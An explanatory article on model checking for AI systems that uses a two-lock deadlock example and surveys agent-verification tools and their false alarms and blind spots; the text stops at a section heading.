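# Model checking AI systems for safety, and what a counterexample tells the developer

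## What model checking decides and what a counterexample is

Model checking is an automated method for finding out whether a mathematical model of a system can ever break a stated requirement. A developer supplies the model and a formal statement of the requirement, and a program called a model checker searches every state the model can reach. If the search finds no violation, the requirement holds for the model. If it finds one, the checker returns a counterexample, an execution of the model that breaks the requirement. Sometimes the checker reaches no verdict because the model is too large for the computer's memory.

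Model checking dates from the early 1980s, when Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France developed it independently. *The Birth of Model Checking*, the slides of a talk by Clarke, quotes his 1981 paper with Emerson, which argued that a mechanical procedure can replace proofs constructed by hand for "finite state concurrent systems". These systems have a limited number of states, and their parts run at the same time. They were the method's first target and still cause trouble today.

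In their textbook *Principles of Model Checking*, Baier and Katoen (2008) stress that a result is only as good as the model behind it, and that correctness is always relative to a specification. Model checking therefore does not cover requirements left out of the specification.

### Transition systems and runs

The usual kind of model is a transition system, which is a set of states, one of them initial, with arrows for the steps that can lead from one state to another. A state records what matters about the system at one moment, which for an ordinary program would be the values of its variables and the current position in the code. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) represents a transition system as a tuple, written here as (S, →, s₀, B). S is a finite set of states, → relates each state to its possible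 successors, s₀ is the initial state, and B is the set of bad states, which the requirement forbids.

A run, or execution, is a path that starts in the initial state and follows the arrows. When a state has several outgoing arrows, the run may take any of them. This choice is nondeterministic rather than random because the model assigns no probabilities to the alternatives. A checker therefore has to cover all of them.

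Most systems of interest have several components, such as agents, controllers or tool servers, each with its own small transition system. Parallel composition combines these into one large transition system, in which each state lists the current state of every component. In a typical step, one component moves and the others stay put. The choice of which component moves next is nondeterministic, so the composition contains a run for every interleaving, that is, every order in which the components' steps can occur. Some steps involve two components at once, as when a process takes a lock and the lock records its new owner. The composition allows such a step only when both components can take it.

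### Two agents and two locks

In an invented example, two software agents work on the same code project. The lock REPO gives its holder exclusive write access to the code repository, and the lock BUILD gives exclusive use of the build machine. A developer agent takes REPO and then BUILD, while a test-runner agent takes them in the opposite order. Neither agent releases a lock until it has acquired both.

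Each agent taken alone is a transition system with three states. In phase 0 it holds no lock, in phase 1 it holds its first lock, and in phase 2 it holds both. From phase 2 it releases both locks in a single step and returns to phase 0. The pair (d, t) denotes the state in which the developer agent is in phase d and the test-runner agent is in phase t. The agents can reach only six of the nine pairs from (0,0), because (2,1), (1,2) and (2,2) would each require both agents to hold the same lock.

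| State (d, t) | Holder of REPO | Holder of BUILD | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), initial | nobody | nobody | (1,0), (0,1) |
| (1,0) | developer agent | nobody | (2,0), (1,1) |
| (0,1) | nobody | test-runner agent | (0,2), (1,1) |
| (2,0) | developer agent | developer agent | (0,0) |
| (0,2) | test-runner agent | test-runner agent | (0,0) |
| (1,1) | developer agent | test-runner agent | none; self-loop added |

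The table has eight transitions, not counting the self-loop. In (2,0) the test-runner agent is due to take BUILD but cannot, so the only possible step is the developer agent's release.

The problem is state (1,1), where the developer agent holds REPO and waits for BUILD, while the test-runner agent holds BUILD and waits for REPO, so neither can ever proceed. Baier and Katoen call this a deadlock, a state in which the whole system has no next step although at least one component has one on its own. State (1,1) fits this definition because the developer agent alone could go from phase 1 to phase 2, but it cannot do so when combined with the test-runner agent.

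The self-loop on (1,1) is a technical convenience that lets a run continue after it reaches the deadlock. Properties are simpler to define if every run is infinite. Baier and Katoen instead add an extra state after the deadlock and let the run loop there. Putting the loop on (1,1) itself has the same effect and keeps the model at six states. The loop represents time passing while nobody moves.

The REPO and BUILD example is a small version of the dining philosophers, a puzzle that goes back to Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two chopsticks to eat. If all five pick up the left one first, in any order, everyone waits forever. Baier and Katoen model the chopsticks as processes, as well as the philosophers. Doing the same for the REPO and BUILD locks, with three states each (free, or held by one agent or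 the other), would raise the number of conceivable combinations from 9 to 81. There would still be only six reachable states, because the agents' phases already determine who holds each lock.

### Safety and liveness

The requirement that the two agents never reach (1,1) is a safety property: something bad never happens. It belongs to the simplest kind, the invariants. An invariant is a condition that must be true in every reachable state, in this case

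¬(d = 1 ∧ t = 1),

or in words, "it is not the case that both agents are in phase 1". The same requirement has a form in temporal logic, a family of notations for statements about how a system behaves over time:

□ ¬(d = 1 ∧ t = 1).

The box means "always". The first formula describes a single state, and the box requires it to hold in every state of every run. The set B of bad states in the transition system then contains only (1,1).

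Not every safety property is an invariant. Baier and Katoen give the example of a cash machine that may pay out money only after the customer has entered a correct PIN. The state in which money comes out isn't enough to show whether the machine broke this rule, because that depends on what happened before. Rules for AI agents often depend on earlier events in the same way. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) mention the rule that authentication must precede data access ("LLM" stands for large language model).

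A property is a safety property if every infinite run that violates it has a finite beginning that guarantees the violation, whatever follows. Baier and Katoen call the sequence of observations along such a beginning a bad prefix. For example, once a cash machine has dispensed money without a PIN, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A finite run is therefore enough to prove that a safety property fails.

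A definition based on bad states, like that of Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, can often cover the cash machine if the developer adds a little memory to the state. One extra bit records whether the customer has entered a correct PIN, and the bad states are those in which money comes out while the bit is unset. The history-dependent rule is then an invariant of a slightly larger model.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the developer agent obtaining both locks, and in this case doing so infinitely often. A run can violate this requirement without any deadlock if the test-runner agent cycles through (0,0), (0,1), (0,2) and back to (0,0) forever and the developer agent never gets a turn. Only the whole infinite run proves the violation, because after any finite number of rounds the developer agent might still move next.

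By these definitions, deadlock freedom is a safety property, even though it sounds like a demand for progress, because a deadlock is a state the system reaches after finitely many steps. A well-known weakness of safety properties is that a system can satisfy them by doing nothing. Two agents that never requested a lock would never deadlock. A developer who checks only the invariant could therefore remove the deadlock by switching one agent off, and the checker would report no violation.

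### Exhaustive search compared with testing

Testing executes the real program on selected inputs and compares what happens with what should happen. Baier and Katoen repeat the standard caution that tests can show that a program has errors but not that it has none, because nobody can try all execution paths. Parallel systems make this worse because the same inputs can lead to different interleavings, and the tester may have little control over which one occurs.

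In the two-lock example, a test suite can look thorough and still be misleading. If every test lets one agent finish its work before the other starts, the tests visit five of the six reachable states and use six of the eight transitions. The two transitions they miss are the only two that lead into (1,1).

Testing the agents by letting them run freely can easily miss the deadlock. Suppose that in each round of work there is one chance in a thousand that the second agent takes its first lock in the short gap between the first agent's two requests. The probability of seeing no deadlock in 500 rounds is then 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent, so most test campaigns of that length would miss it. The rarity of the event makes no difference to a model checker, because the arrow from (1,0) to (1,1) is in the model and the search follows it like any other.

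Baier and Katoen report that model checking found five previously unknown errors in an execution module of the controller for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testing missed a bug identical to one that model checking had found, and the bug caused a deadlock during a flight experiment 96 million kilometres from Earth.

Testing is still useful because the search covers only the model, while tests run the program itself. A coding error that isn't in the model can only show up in the program. The model can also have a failure that the real system doesn't. If the real lock service grants both locks together or not at all, the real agents can never reach (1,1), and the model's failing run is spurious, meaning that the real system cannot perform it.

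### Whether AI systems are this kind of system

Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues open their paper by claiming that AI systems are generally parallel systems operating in complex environments, and so are suited to techniques such as model checking. They state this in two sentences without arguing for it, which leaves open how far it holds.

Model checking's framework fits the way the parts of an AI system work together rather well. In an LLM agent, a language model selects and sequences tool calls and subtasks, and tool servers carry them out. Other agents may be using the same files, and a user may step in at any moment. Each acts at its own pace, so the system can be modeled as a parallel composition of processes. The environment, meaning everything outside the system that can affect it, can be modeled as one more process. Baier and Katoen say nondeterministic choice can represent an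 unpredictable environment, such as a human user, as well as the order of parallel steps and conflicts over a shared resource. In their example, the customer of a drinks machine picks beer or soda, and the model includes both choices because the designer cannot know which the customer will pick.

The claim is weaker for what goes on inside a language model. Baier and Katoen say that model checking suits applications dominated by control better than those dominated by data, because data typically range over infinite domains. Language models, which take in and produce text, are heavily dominated by data. Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of LLM agents, describe model checking as the most common algorithmic basis in this literature. They also write that language models are stochastic, which breaks classical assumptions,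 and that no system yet gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plans at the level of whole tasks. The problem they define is also narrower in one respect than checking the two-lock model. They define it as checking whether one particular plan, a finite sequence of actions, satisfies a temporal-logic formula, while a check of the two-lock model covers every run that the two agents can produce together.

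The experiments of Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues don't settle the question either. They analyse models of railway switches at Dresden Central Station, communication protocols, the dining philosophers and a game of peg solitaire, among others, and none of these contains a learned component. It seems defensible to claim only that model checking suits the part of an AI system in which components compete for resources, wait and hand work over, provided that the developer can represent each learned component by the set of actions it might take. The two-lock model represents its learned components this way. It contains only the taking and releasing of locks, which is all the deadlock depends on, and omits the code that the developer agent writes and its reasons for writing it.

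### The counterexample

Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues define a counterexample precisely. Given a transition system with bad states B, a finite sequence of states ρ₀ρ₁…ρₖ is a counterexample if

- it is the beginning of a run, so that ρ₀ is the initial state and each later state follows from the one before by an arrow;
- ρₖ is in B, and none of the earlier states is;
- no state occurs in it twice.

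In short, it is a loop-free path from the initial state to the first bad state. The two-lock example has exactly two of them:

(0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,0), (0,1), (1,1).

In the first counterexample, the developer agent takes REPO, then the test-runner agent takes BUILD, and both are stuck. In the second, the same two events occur in the opposite order. Both counterexamples have two steps, the fewest possible, because no single arrow leads from (0,0) to (1,1).

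Without the ban on repeated states, there would be infinitely many failing runs, because the agents can complete any number of rounds of work before they block each other. Removing the loops reduces each of these runs to one of the two above. In any finite transition system, removing the loops from a path to a bad state leaves a path to that state with fewer steps than the system has states, so if a violation is possible, the ban still leaves a run that shows it.

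A counterexample can be much shorter than the log of a real failure. If the real agents jam after 300 clean rounds, the log includes all 300, while the counterexample has only two steps. This mostly helps the developer find the fault, but the counterexample is a reconstruction of how the failure can happen, not a record of a particular incident.

A developer can also check a counterexample without trusting the tool that produced it. To confirm the first one above, the developer looks up two arrows in the table and checks that the last state is forbidden. For larger models, Baier and Katoen describe replaying the failing run in a simulator.

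A counterexample proves that the model can fail and shows one way it does, but the developer still needs to know which part to change. Opinions differ on how much the counterexample helps with this. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis write in *Model Checking*, the published version of their Turing Award lecture, that it "shows the source of the problem". Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues are more cautious. They write that the run demonstrates that an error exists, but that it is not obvious which part of the model is responsible. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) write in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, a survey of formal work on causes, that model checking provides knowledge that a system violates its specification, but usually no understanding of why.

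The two-lock example supports the cautious view. Its counterexample consists of one step by each agent, and both steps follow the rules that the developer wrote. The developer could remove the deadlock by reversing the order in which either agent takes its locks, or by changing the scheduler, which decides which agent moves next, so that the first agent finishes. The counterexample does not show which fix to choose.

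## Building a model of an AI system and its environment

The two-lock model has only six states because it leaves out everything except the locks. With a real AI system, the developer has to decide what to include for every part, and a wrong decision can change the verdict. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the checking task as

E ∥ M ⊨ P.

M is the system, E is its environment, and P is the property. The two bars mean that E and M run in parallel, and ⊨ means "satisfies". One of Wing's examples is a program that uses locks and must not deadlock. In the two-lock example, M could be the developer agent, and E could include the test-runner agent. Without E, the developer agent cycles through its three phases and never gets stuck, so the check passes. The deadlock appears only when the model includes the test-runner agent.

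Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, start from the same three inputs and list five challenges that AI systems add:

- The developer may not know which features of the environment matter.
- It is unclear how to write a formal specification for some components, such as one that distinguishes people from other objects on the road.
- A learned component is hard to model, and it may change as new data arrive.
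- Most search methods answer yes-or-no questions, while many AI systems call for statements about probability or performance.
- There is no theory yet for composing learned and ordinary parts so that the whole is correct by design.

They recommend specifying what the whole system must do, for example that a car keeps a minimum distance from every object, and leaving the learned component out of the requirement. The two-lock invariant follows this advice, since it refers to the agents' phases and not to language models. The developer still has to model the learned component and the environment.

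### Too much behaviour or too little

A model can include runs that the real system cannot perform, or omit runs that it can. If the model includes every real run and some extra ones, a safety property that holds in the model also holds in the real system, because the search has covered every real run. However, a counterexample may be a false alarm, since it may be one of the extra runs. If the model includes only real runs but omits some, every counterexample is genuine, but the real system may still violate the property even if the model passes. Many models both include extra runs and omit real ones, and then neither a pass nor a counterexample is conclusive.

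The table lists the main ways to represent a learned part such as a language model. A label is a fact about a state that can appear in the property.

| Representation | States | Transitions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic choice | positions in the surrounding program, plus shared resources | one for each output the learned part might give | action taken, holder of each resource |
| Generated plan | points in the plan's code, with facts recorded so far | possible next points | tool called, origin of its arguments, earlier calls |
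| Workflow graph | a node of the graph paired with a state of a policy automaton | edges of the graph | kind of node, tools it uses |
| Markov chain | combinations of true and false facts | possible steps, with estimated probabilities | safe or unsafe |
| Trained policy | states of the environment | results of the action the policy picks | facts about the environment |

### A choice over every possible output

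The simplest way to model a language model is to assume it can give any possible answer. *AgentVerify*, a preprint on checking AI agents, treats the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside a larger finite-state system. Whenever the surrounding program calls the language model for the next action, the system has one transition for each possible answer. TraceFix, a tool that checks agents' coordination protocols for deadlock, also uses nondeterministic choice.

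A language model can produce an unlimited number of texts, so the developer needs a finite list of answers. If the model is part of an agent that calls tools, the agent's set of tools provides most of this list. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal description in which the language model returns a string and a runtime program turns it into a call to one of a fixed, finite set of tools. The arguments of the call can still be arbitrary text, so the developer has to sort them into groups, such as "an order that belongs to this user" and "any other order".

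In the two-lock model, each agent takes its locks in a set order. Suppose instead that a language model picks the order, and the developer assumes nothing about its picks. Each lock can then be free, held by the developer agent or held by the test-runner agent, in any combination. This gives nine reachable states instead of six, and two are deadlocks. One is the original (1,1). In the other, the developer agent holds BUILD and the test-runner agent holds REPO. If the developer agent's instructions always lead it to take REPO first, the second deadlock is a false alarm.

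If such a model passes the check, the result holds for any prompt and any version of the language model, provided that the list includes every answer the language model can give. For example, if the agent can delete a lock file with a shell command and the list omits this, the check can miss a fault.

This representation suits safety properties better than liveness properties. A language model that is allowed to do anything may never request a lock, so the requirement that the developer agent eventually obtains both locks fails, even if no real language model would behave that way.

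There is little experimental evidence for this representation. Dantas and colleagues place *AgentVerify* among the studies at high risk of bias, a group of preprints and early-stage papers with problems such as limited evaluation or unquantified claims. The main support for the representation is therefore the logical argument that a model including every possible output cannot miss one.

### A generated plan translated into states

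An agent that writes down its whole plan before acting gives the developer something more specific to check. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks such plans before the agent calls any tool. It extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design with two language models. One model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and the other, which has no access to tools, extracts data from documents and messages. CaMeLoT parses the plan, turns each tool call, assignment, branch and loop into a few states, and passes the result to the model checker nuXmv.

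Their smallest example is a plan with three steps: read the messages in a channel, have the second language model find Bob's email address in them, and send a message to that address. The model has five states in a row, one for the start, one for each step and one for the end. Every value carries a label for its origin, and a value computed from several others gets the least trusted label among them. The address comes from the second language model, so it counts as tainted, which means that its origin is not trusted. The requirement is

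AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted).

This formula is in computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic that distinguishes "on every run" (A) from "on some run" (E). G means "always" and F means "eventually". The model checker nuXmv finds a violation at the third step, where the plan sends the message to a tainted recipient.

The model keeps the order of the steps and the origin of the data, but it drops the conditions that decide which way a branch goes. Suppose a plan says "if the alert is severe, request approval" and later "if the alert is severe, isolate the host". In the real program, both conditions are true or both are false, as long as the severity doesn't change in between. But the model also allows a run that skips the approval and then isolates the host, so nuXmv would report a violation that cannot happen in the real program.

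Loops can cause false alarms too. Nikolaou and colleagues list AF(done), "every run eventually finishes", among their patterns. In the model, a loop can always repeat once more, so some run never leaves it. Any plan with a loop therefore fails this requirement unless the model rules out endless repetition.

For some requirements the error goes the other way. CaMeLoT can derive requirements from the user's prompt, and one of these is that after the agent has looked at the transaction history, changing the password must remain possible:

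AG(call_get_most_recent_transactions ⇒ EF(call_update_password)).

A requirement that some run of a certain kind exists is easier to satisfy when the model includes runs the real system can't produce. For example, if a plan changes the password only under a condition that can never be true, the model still contains that branch, so a check that the password can be changed wrongly passes. The rule that extra behaviour can only produce false alarms therefore holds just for requirements about every run.

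Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL, which checks each tool call during execution, on the 97 user tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The tasks contained no attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans, and CaMeLoT repaired rejected plans only by replacing unsupported operations. In 22 tasks, both systems permitted a plan that failed to do what the user had asked. In the other 75, both permitted the plan in 42 and both blocked it in 17, while only CaMeLoT permitted it in 9 and only CaMeL permitted it in 7.

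The 16 disagreements include errors in both directions. CaMeLoT does not model who may read a document, which CaMeL tracks during execution, so it accepts some plans that CaMeL stops. CaMeLoT also marks a value as tainted whenever it cannot determine the value's origin in advance, which probably explains most of the seven plans that only CaMeL accepted. CaMeLoT blocked 24 plans, about a quarter of the total, all for ordinary requests. Some of these blocks were correct, since a plan for an ordinary request can still break a policy, but a developer should expect to rewrite many harmless plans.

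Another experiment used a workflow for security analysts and seven temporal requirements, such as that an agent must confirm a host before isolating it. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one safe plan and seven variants, each breaking one requirement. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this gap because they had chosen the requirements to go beyond what CaMeL can express. The experiment confirms that the translation preserves the order of steps, but it does not measure how often real plans break such rules.

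The requirement can be wrong, as well as the model of the system. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. CaMeLoT limits the language model to picking from ten templates, such as "b only after a", and ordinary code writes the formula. In 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, this method identified exactly the state-changing tools that the task required. The two results are not directly comparable, because naming the right tools is easier than translating a whole description. Still, a fixed vocabulary removes one source of error. When four language models wrote CTL formulas directly, each produced at least one formula that was malformed or used a name that did not exist.

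### A workflow graph combined with policy automata

Many developers fix the possible order of steps themselves. Agent frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI let them define a workflow of language model calls, tool calls, routing decisions and human approvals. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts a graph of these steps from the framework's objects, so nobody has to write the model by hand. For an email workflow with eight nodes, the paper estimates that a hand-written model for the model checker SPIN would take about 60 lines.

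An agent sorts incoming email into urgent and normal, then drafts and sends a reply. The developer has added a drafting step for normal email but forgotten to connect it to the sending step. Agentproof reports the path from the start through the classifier, the router and the normal-email handler to the drafting step, where the workflow stops. A test finds this fault only if it includes a normal email.

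To check rules about order, Agentproof turns each policy into an automaton, a machine that changes state as events occur and enters a violation state when those events break the policy. The search then covers pairs made up of a graph node and an automaton state. The number of pairs is at most the number of nodes multiplied by the number of automaton states. The largest case in the benchmark had 24 pairs, from a graph with 12 nodes and an automaton with two states.

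Xavier and colleagues tested this on 18 workflows they had written themselves to include typical defects. Agentproof found structural defects in five and a missing human approval step in ten. They warn that these rates show what the tool can detect, not how common such defects are. They also compared the search with 180 random simulated runs, ten for each workflow. For two common types of policy, the search found every violation that appeared in the simulated runs, plus a missing review that did not appear in any of the ten runs of that workflow.

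Agentproof treats every conditional edge as one that the workflow might take, so it can raise false alarms about paths that a router would never choose. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They prove that if the search reports no violation, no path through the graph violates the policy. This guarantee covers the real workflow only if every real run is a path in the graph, which isn't always the case.

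Parallel branches are one exception, because the paper defines a run as visiting one node after another along the edges, even where the framework starts several branches at once. If the two agents of the two-lock example were parallel branches, each path would follow one agent through its locks, and no path would contain the deadlock. CaMeLoT has a similar gap because it models a single plan with one current position. These tools can check one agent's steps, but a developer worried about two agents blocking each other needs the parallel composition.

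The extraction step can also hide faults. For LangGraph, Agentproof recognises a human approval step by the word "human" in its name. An approval step with a different name leads to a false alarm. A text-editing step named "humanize_reply" would count as an approval, so the tool would overlook a missing one. Some frameworks also allow an agent to change the graph while it runs. The earlier verdict doesn't cover the changed graph, which the developer would need to check separately.

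The policies need the same care as the model. One of Agentproof's patterns is written a → F b, which usually means that b must eventually follow a, but the automaton defined in the paper enters its violation state only if a happens a second time before b. If the policy is that a human must review each draft, a workflow that drafts one email and ends without review never reaches that state. Xavier and colleagues report finding a missing review, so the program may apply a further rule at the end of a run, but their definition doesn't include one.

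### A Markov chain estimated from recorded runs

Plans and workflow graphs show what can happen but not how likely it is. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), called Pro2Guard in an earlier version, estimates probabilities from recordings of an agent at work. Its model is a discrete-time Markov chain, a transition system in which each arrow has a probability and the probabilities of the arrows leaving a state add up to 1.

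A domain expert first chooses a list of yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert labels some states unsafe. ProbGuard then counts how often the recorded runs went from one state to another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 times, so that transition gets a probability of 31/184, or about 17 per cent. While the robot is working, ProbGuard uses these transition probabilities to calculate how likely it is to stay safe from its current state, and steps in when that probability falls below a threshold.

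Counting alone would give probability zero to any step that the recordings happen not to contain. Wang and colleagues therefore add a small constant α for each step that the expert considers possible. In its usual form, this estimate is

P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + α·kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded steps from state i to state j, nᵢ is the number of all recorded steps from i, and kᵢ is the number of possible next states.

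In the two-lock example, the result can depend heavily on α. Suppose a developer records 500 rounds without a deadlock, and the developer agent moved first in 250 of them. The recordings then contain 250 steps from (1,0) to (2,0) and none to the deadlock at (1,1). Without α, the chain has no arrow from (1,0) to (1,1). With α = 1, the probability of that step is 1/252, or about 0.4 per cent. With α = 0.1, it is about 0.04 per cent. If the true figure is 0.1 per cent, as in the earlier calculation about testing, the first estimate is about four times the true value and the second is less than half of it. If the expert wrongly rules the step out, the estimate stays at zero whatever α is.

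The choice of which facts the states record can also cause errors, because the next step in a Markov chain depends only on the current state. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the states record only the stove and the robot's location, the state is the same after one minute away as after nine, so the states must also record the elapsed time.

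Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard as a monitor for household agents and simulated self-driving cars. In the household tasks, prompting the agent again after a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent and kept 80.4 per cent of the unmonitored agent's task completion. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6 per cent, but also lowered task completion further. In the driving scenarios, at a threshold that produced no false alarms, ProbGuard warned of violations at most 15.84 seconds ahead.

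These are good results for a monitor, but the chain is not a proof. It can both overstate and understate the danger, and its numbers describe the conditions during the recordings. A faster build machine would change how often the two agents overlap, and therefore the probability of deadlock. Seshia and colleagues recommend including the uncertainty of learned numbers in the model itself, for example by giving a transition a range of probabilities. For the step into the deadlock, a range from 0 to 1 per cent would describe the 250 recordings more accurately than any single value.

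### The trained policy, queried state by state

A developer who has the trained policy can use it directly to build the model, without estimating its behavior. A policy is a function that takes what an agent observes and returns an action. The program that builds the model starts in the initial state, runs the policy to get its action there, and adds only the steps that this action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. COOL-MC, a tool that Dennis Gross and colleagues published in 2022, works this way for policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). It passes the finished model to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems. The model leaves out every state that the policy never reaches, so it can be far smaller than a model of the whole environment.

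Suppose both agents in the two-lock example have trained policies that observe both locks and request their first lock only when both are free. In (0,1) the developer agent's policy returns "wait", so the program adds no arrow to (1,1). The test-runner agent's policy also returns "wait" in (1,0), so the program adds no arrow from there to (1,1) either. The finished model has five states, six transitions and no deadlock.

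The real agents could still deadlock. In the model, an agent looks at the locks and takes one in a single step. If the real agents look first and send their requests a moment later, both can see two free locks, and then each can take one. The model then leaves out the deadlock, even though it represents the policies exactly, because it has the timing of lock access wrong.

Language models are a harder case. They usually sample their output, so querying them once in each state isn't enough. The program would need the probability of every action, or it would have to include every action that might occur, which leads back to nondeterministic choice. The input also keeps growing. The runtime described by Kamath and colleagues adds each tool call and its result to the language model's input. Two visits to the same lock state can therefore give different inputs and different actions, and a model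 of the system that treats these visits as one state may miss some of the actions.

The result also applies only to the policy that the developer checked. Seshia and colleagues point out that if a component keeps learning, the developer has to allow for later changes during verification or repeat the check as the component changes.

### The environment and its assumptions

Seshia and colleagues say that developers of traditional applications could usually model the environment as a nondeterministic process with some constraints, and accept that the model allowed behaviour that could not happen. They doubt that this works for a self-driving car in city traffic. It may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model in which other road users can do anything is likely to produce so many false alarms that the check is useless. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing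 systems with learned parts, adds that it may be uncertain which people and robots are present, let alone what they intend.

A software agent's environment is often easier to describe, because much of it consists of programs with documented interfaces. Kamath and colleagues model all of an agent's tools as one shared state. A call takes this state, the name of a tool and its arguments, and returns an output and a new state. Some rules require this state. In one of their examples, a shop must issue refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The agent's earlier calls may not show how the customer paid, so the model needs a variable for the payment method. CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes and therefore has no such variable.

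In Kamath and colleagues' rules for tool calls, the shared state changes when the agent makes a call. If a second agent or a staff member can edit the same order, a fact the agent has just checked may be false by the time it acts. The developer can model this by adding a process that may change the order at any moment. If nobody edits orders at that stage in practice, the added process will cause false alarms.

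A single wrong assumption can make a model both raise false alarms and miss real failures. The two-lock model assumes that an agent keeps a lock until it releases it, but some lock services take locks back after a time limit. With such a service, the deadlock reported at (1,1) is a false alarm, because it ends when one of the locks expires. However, the developer agent may lose REPO while it is still writing to the repository, and the test-runner agent may then take the lock and start writing too. The two-lock model cannot show this failure, because none of its states has two agents writing at once.

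The model also omits some network and user behavior. In the model, taking a lock is one step, but over a network it consists of a request and a reply. If the reply is lost, the lock service lists the developer agent as the holder of REPO, but the agent has no record of holding it and will not release it. REPO can also stay locked if a user closes the developer agent's session in phase 1 and nothing cleans up the lock. To include these cases, the developer would add a step in which a reply is lost and a step in which a session ends, both possible at any time.

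Wing notes that verification must assume that E and P are correct, so confidence in them must come from elsewhere. She discusses the same problem for assumptions about the data a learned model will receive, and suggests testing them with statistical tools or starting with ones simple enough for a person to inspect.

Seshia and colleagues propose looking for an assumption about the environment that is strong enough to guarantee the property and that the system can monitor while it runs. They report that this has worked in simple cases but needs more research to become practical. In the two-lock example, one such assumption is that the test-runner agent never holds BUILD without also holding REPO. If the assumption holds, the agents cannot reach (1,1), and the lock service can monitor the assumption because it grants every lock. The assumption is stronger than necessary, since it also forbids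 harmless runs in which the test-runner agent takes BUILD, then REPO, and finishes its work. Seshia and colleagues accept that an assumption may have to exclude some harmless runs to be easy to monitor.

The lock service has to check each request before granting it, because an alarm from a monitor that checks afterward can come too late. If the test-runner agent takes BUILD while REPO is free, the alarm leaves time to keep the developer agent from taking REPO. But if the developer agent already holds REPO, taking BUILD both breaks the assumption and causes the deadlock.

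## Running the search and testing whether the counterexample is real

Once the developer has a model and a property, the search itself is automatic. For safety properties, the usual method is breadth-first search, which finds every state one step from the initial state, then every state two steps away, and so on. TLC, a model checker for the specification language TLA+, works this way. *TLC Model Checker*, a short guide taken from Markus Kuppe's master's thesis, describes what TLC stores during the search:

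- a queue of states that it has found but not yet explored;
- a set of the states it has already seen, which keeps it from exploring any state twice;
- the predecessor of each state, meaning the state from which the search first reached it.

### Breadth-first search on the two-lock model

The checker takes a state from the front of the queue, finds its possible next states and adds the new ones to the back. It also tests each new state against the property. In the two-lock model, the checker finds the bad state almost at once.

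| State explored | New states and their predecessor | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | (0,0), no predecessor | (0,0) |
| (0,0) | (1,0) and (0,1), from (0,0) | (1,0), (0,1) |
| (1,0) | (2,0) and (1,1), from (1,0) | search stops, because (1,1) is bad |

The checker then traces the failing run backwards. The predecessor of (1,1) is (1,0), and the predecessor of (1,0) is (0,0), which has none. In forward order, the run is (0,0), (1,0), (1,1). The search never explores (0,1), so it does not report the other counterexample, in which the test-runner agent moves first.

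If the model had no bad state, the search would continue until the queue was empty. In a finite model, the queue would eventually empty because the search keeps a set of seen states and never adds the same state twice. For instance, the only step from (2,0) leads back to (0,0), which is already in the set.

Breadth-first search returns a shortest failing run because it explores states in the order it finds them. It can only find a state three steps from the start by exploring one that is two steps away, and by then it has found and tested every state within two steps. So no bad state is closer to the start than the first one it finds.

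This guarantee depends on the settings. In a 2017 mailing-list thread, *DieHarder3 alternative solutions (new user)*, a new user asked why TLC had returned a run of nine steps when one of seven existed. Leslie Lamport, who created TLA+, replied that TLC is only approximately breadth-first when several threads share the work. A developer who needs the shortest run can use a single thread. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) used 12 threads, so the failing runs they call minimal, including one of 97 steps, may not be the shortest.

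TLC can also check for deadlocks without a formula by looking for states that have no successor, as the blog post *TLA⁺ is more than a DSL for breadth-first search* (2024) describes. The two-lock model would pass this check as it stands, because the self-loop makes (1,1) its own successor. To find the deadlock, the developer has to leave out the self-loop or check the invariant.

### Rules about the order of events

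The search can test an invariant one state at a time, but to test a rule about the order of events, it must also record what happened earlier. Suppose the test-runner agent may not take BUILD until the developer agent has held both locks, because before then there is no new code to test. State (0,1) breaks this rule at the start of a run, but not after the developer agent has held both locks.

As in Agentproof, an automaton that detects violations of the rule can run alongside the model. Here it starts in "no code yet" and moves to "code written" when the developer agent reaches phase 2, or to "violated" if the test-runner agent takes BUILD before then. In the combined search, (0,1) is a bad state when paired with "violated" but harmless when paired with "code written".

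The automaton describes the violation because the developer wants to know whether any run breaks the rule. Finding a run that obeys the rule would not settle this, since another run might break it. But if the automaton accepts no run of the model, every run obeys the rule. Debbi (2018), in the survey *Counterexamples in Model Checking*, calls this a test of emptiness, because the checker tests whether the set of model runs that the automaton accepts is empty. Any run in that set is a counterexample.

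### How the number of states grows

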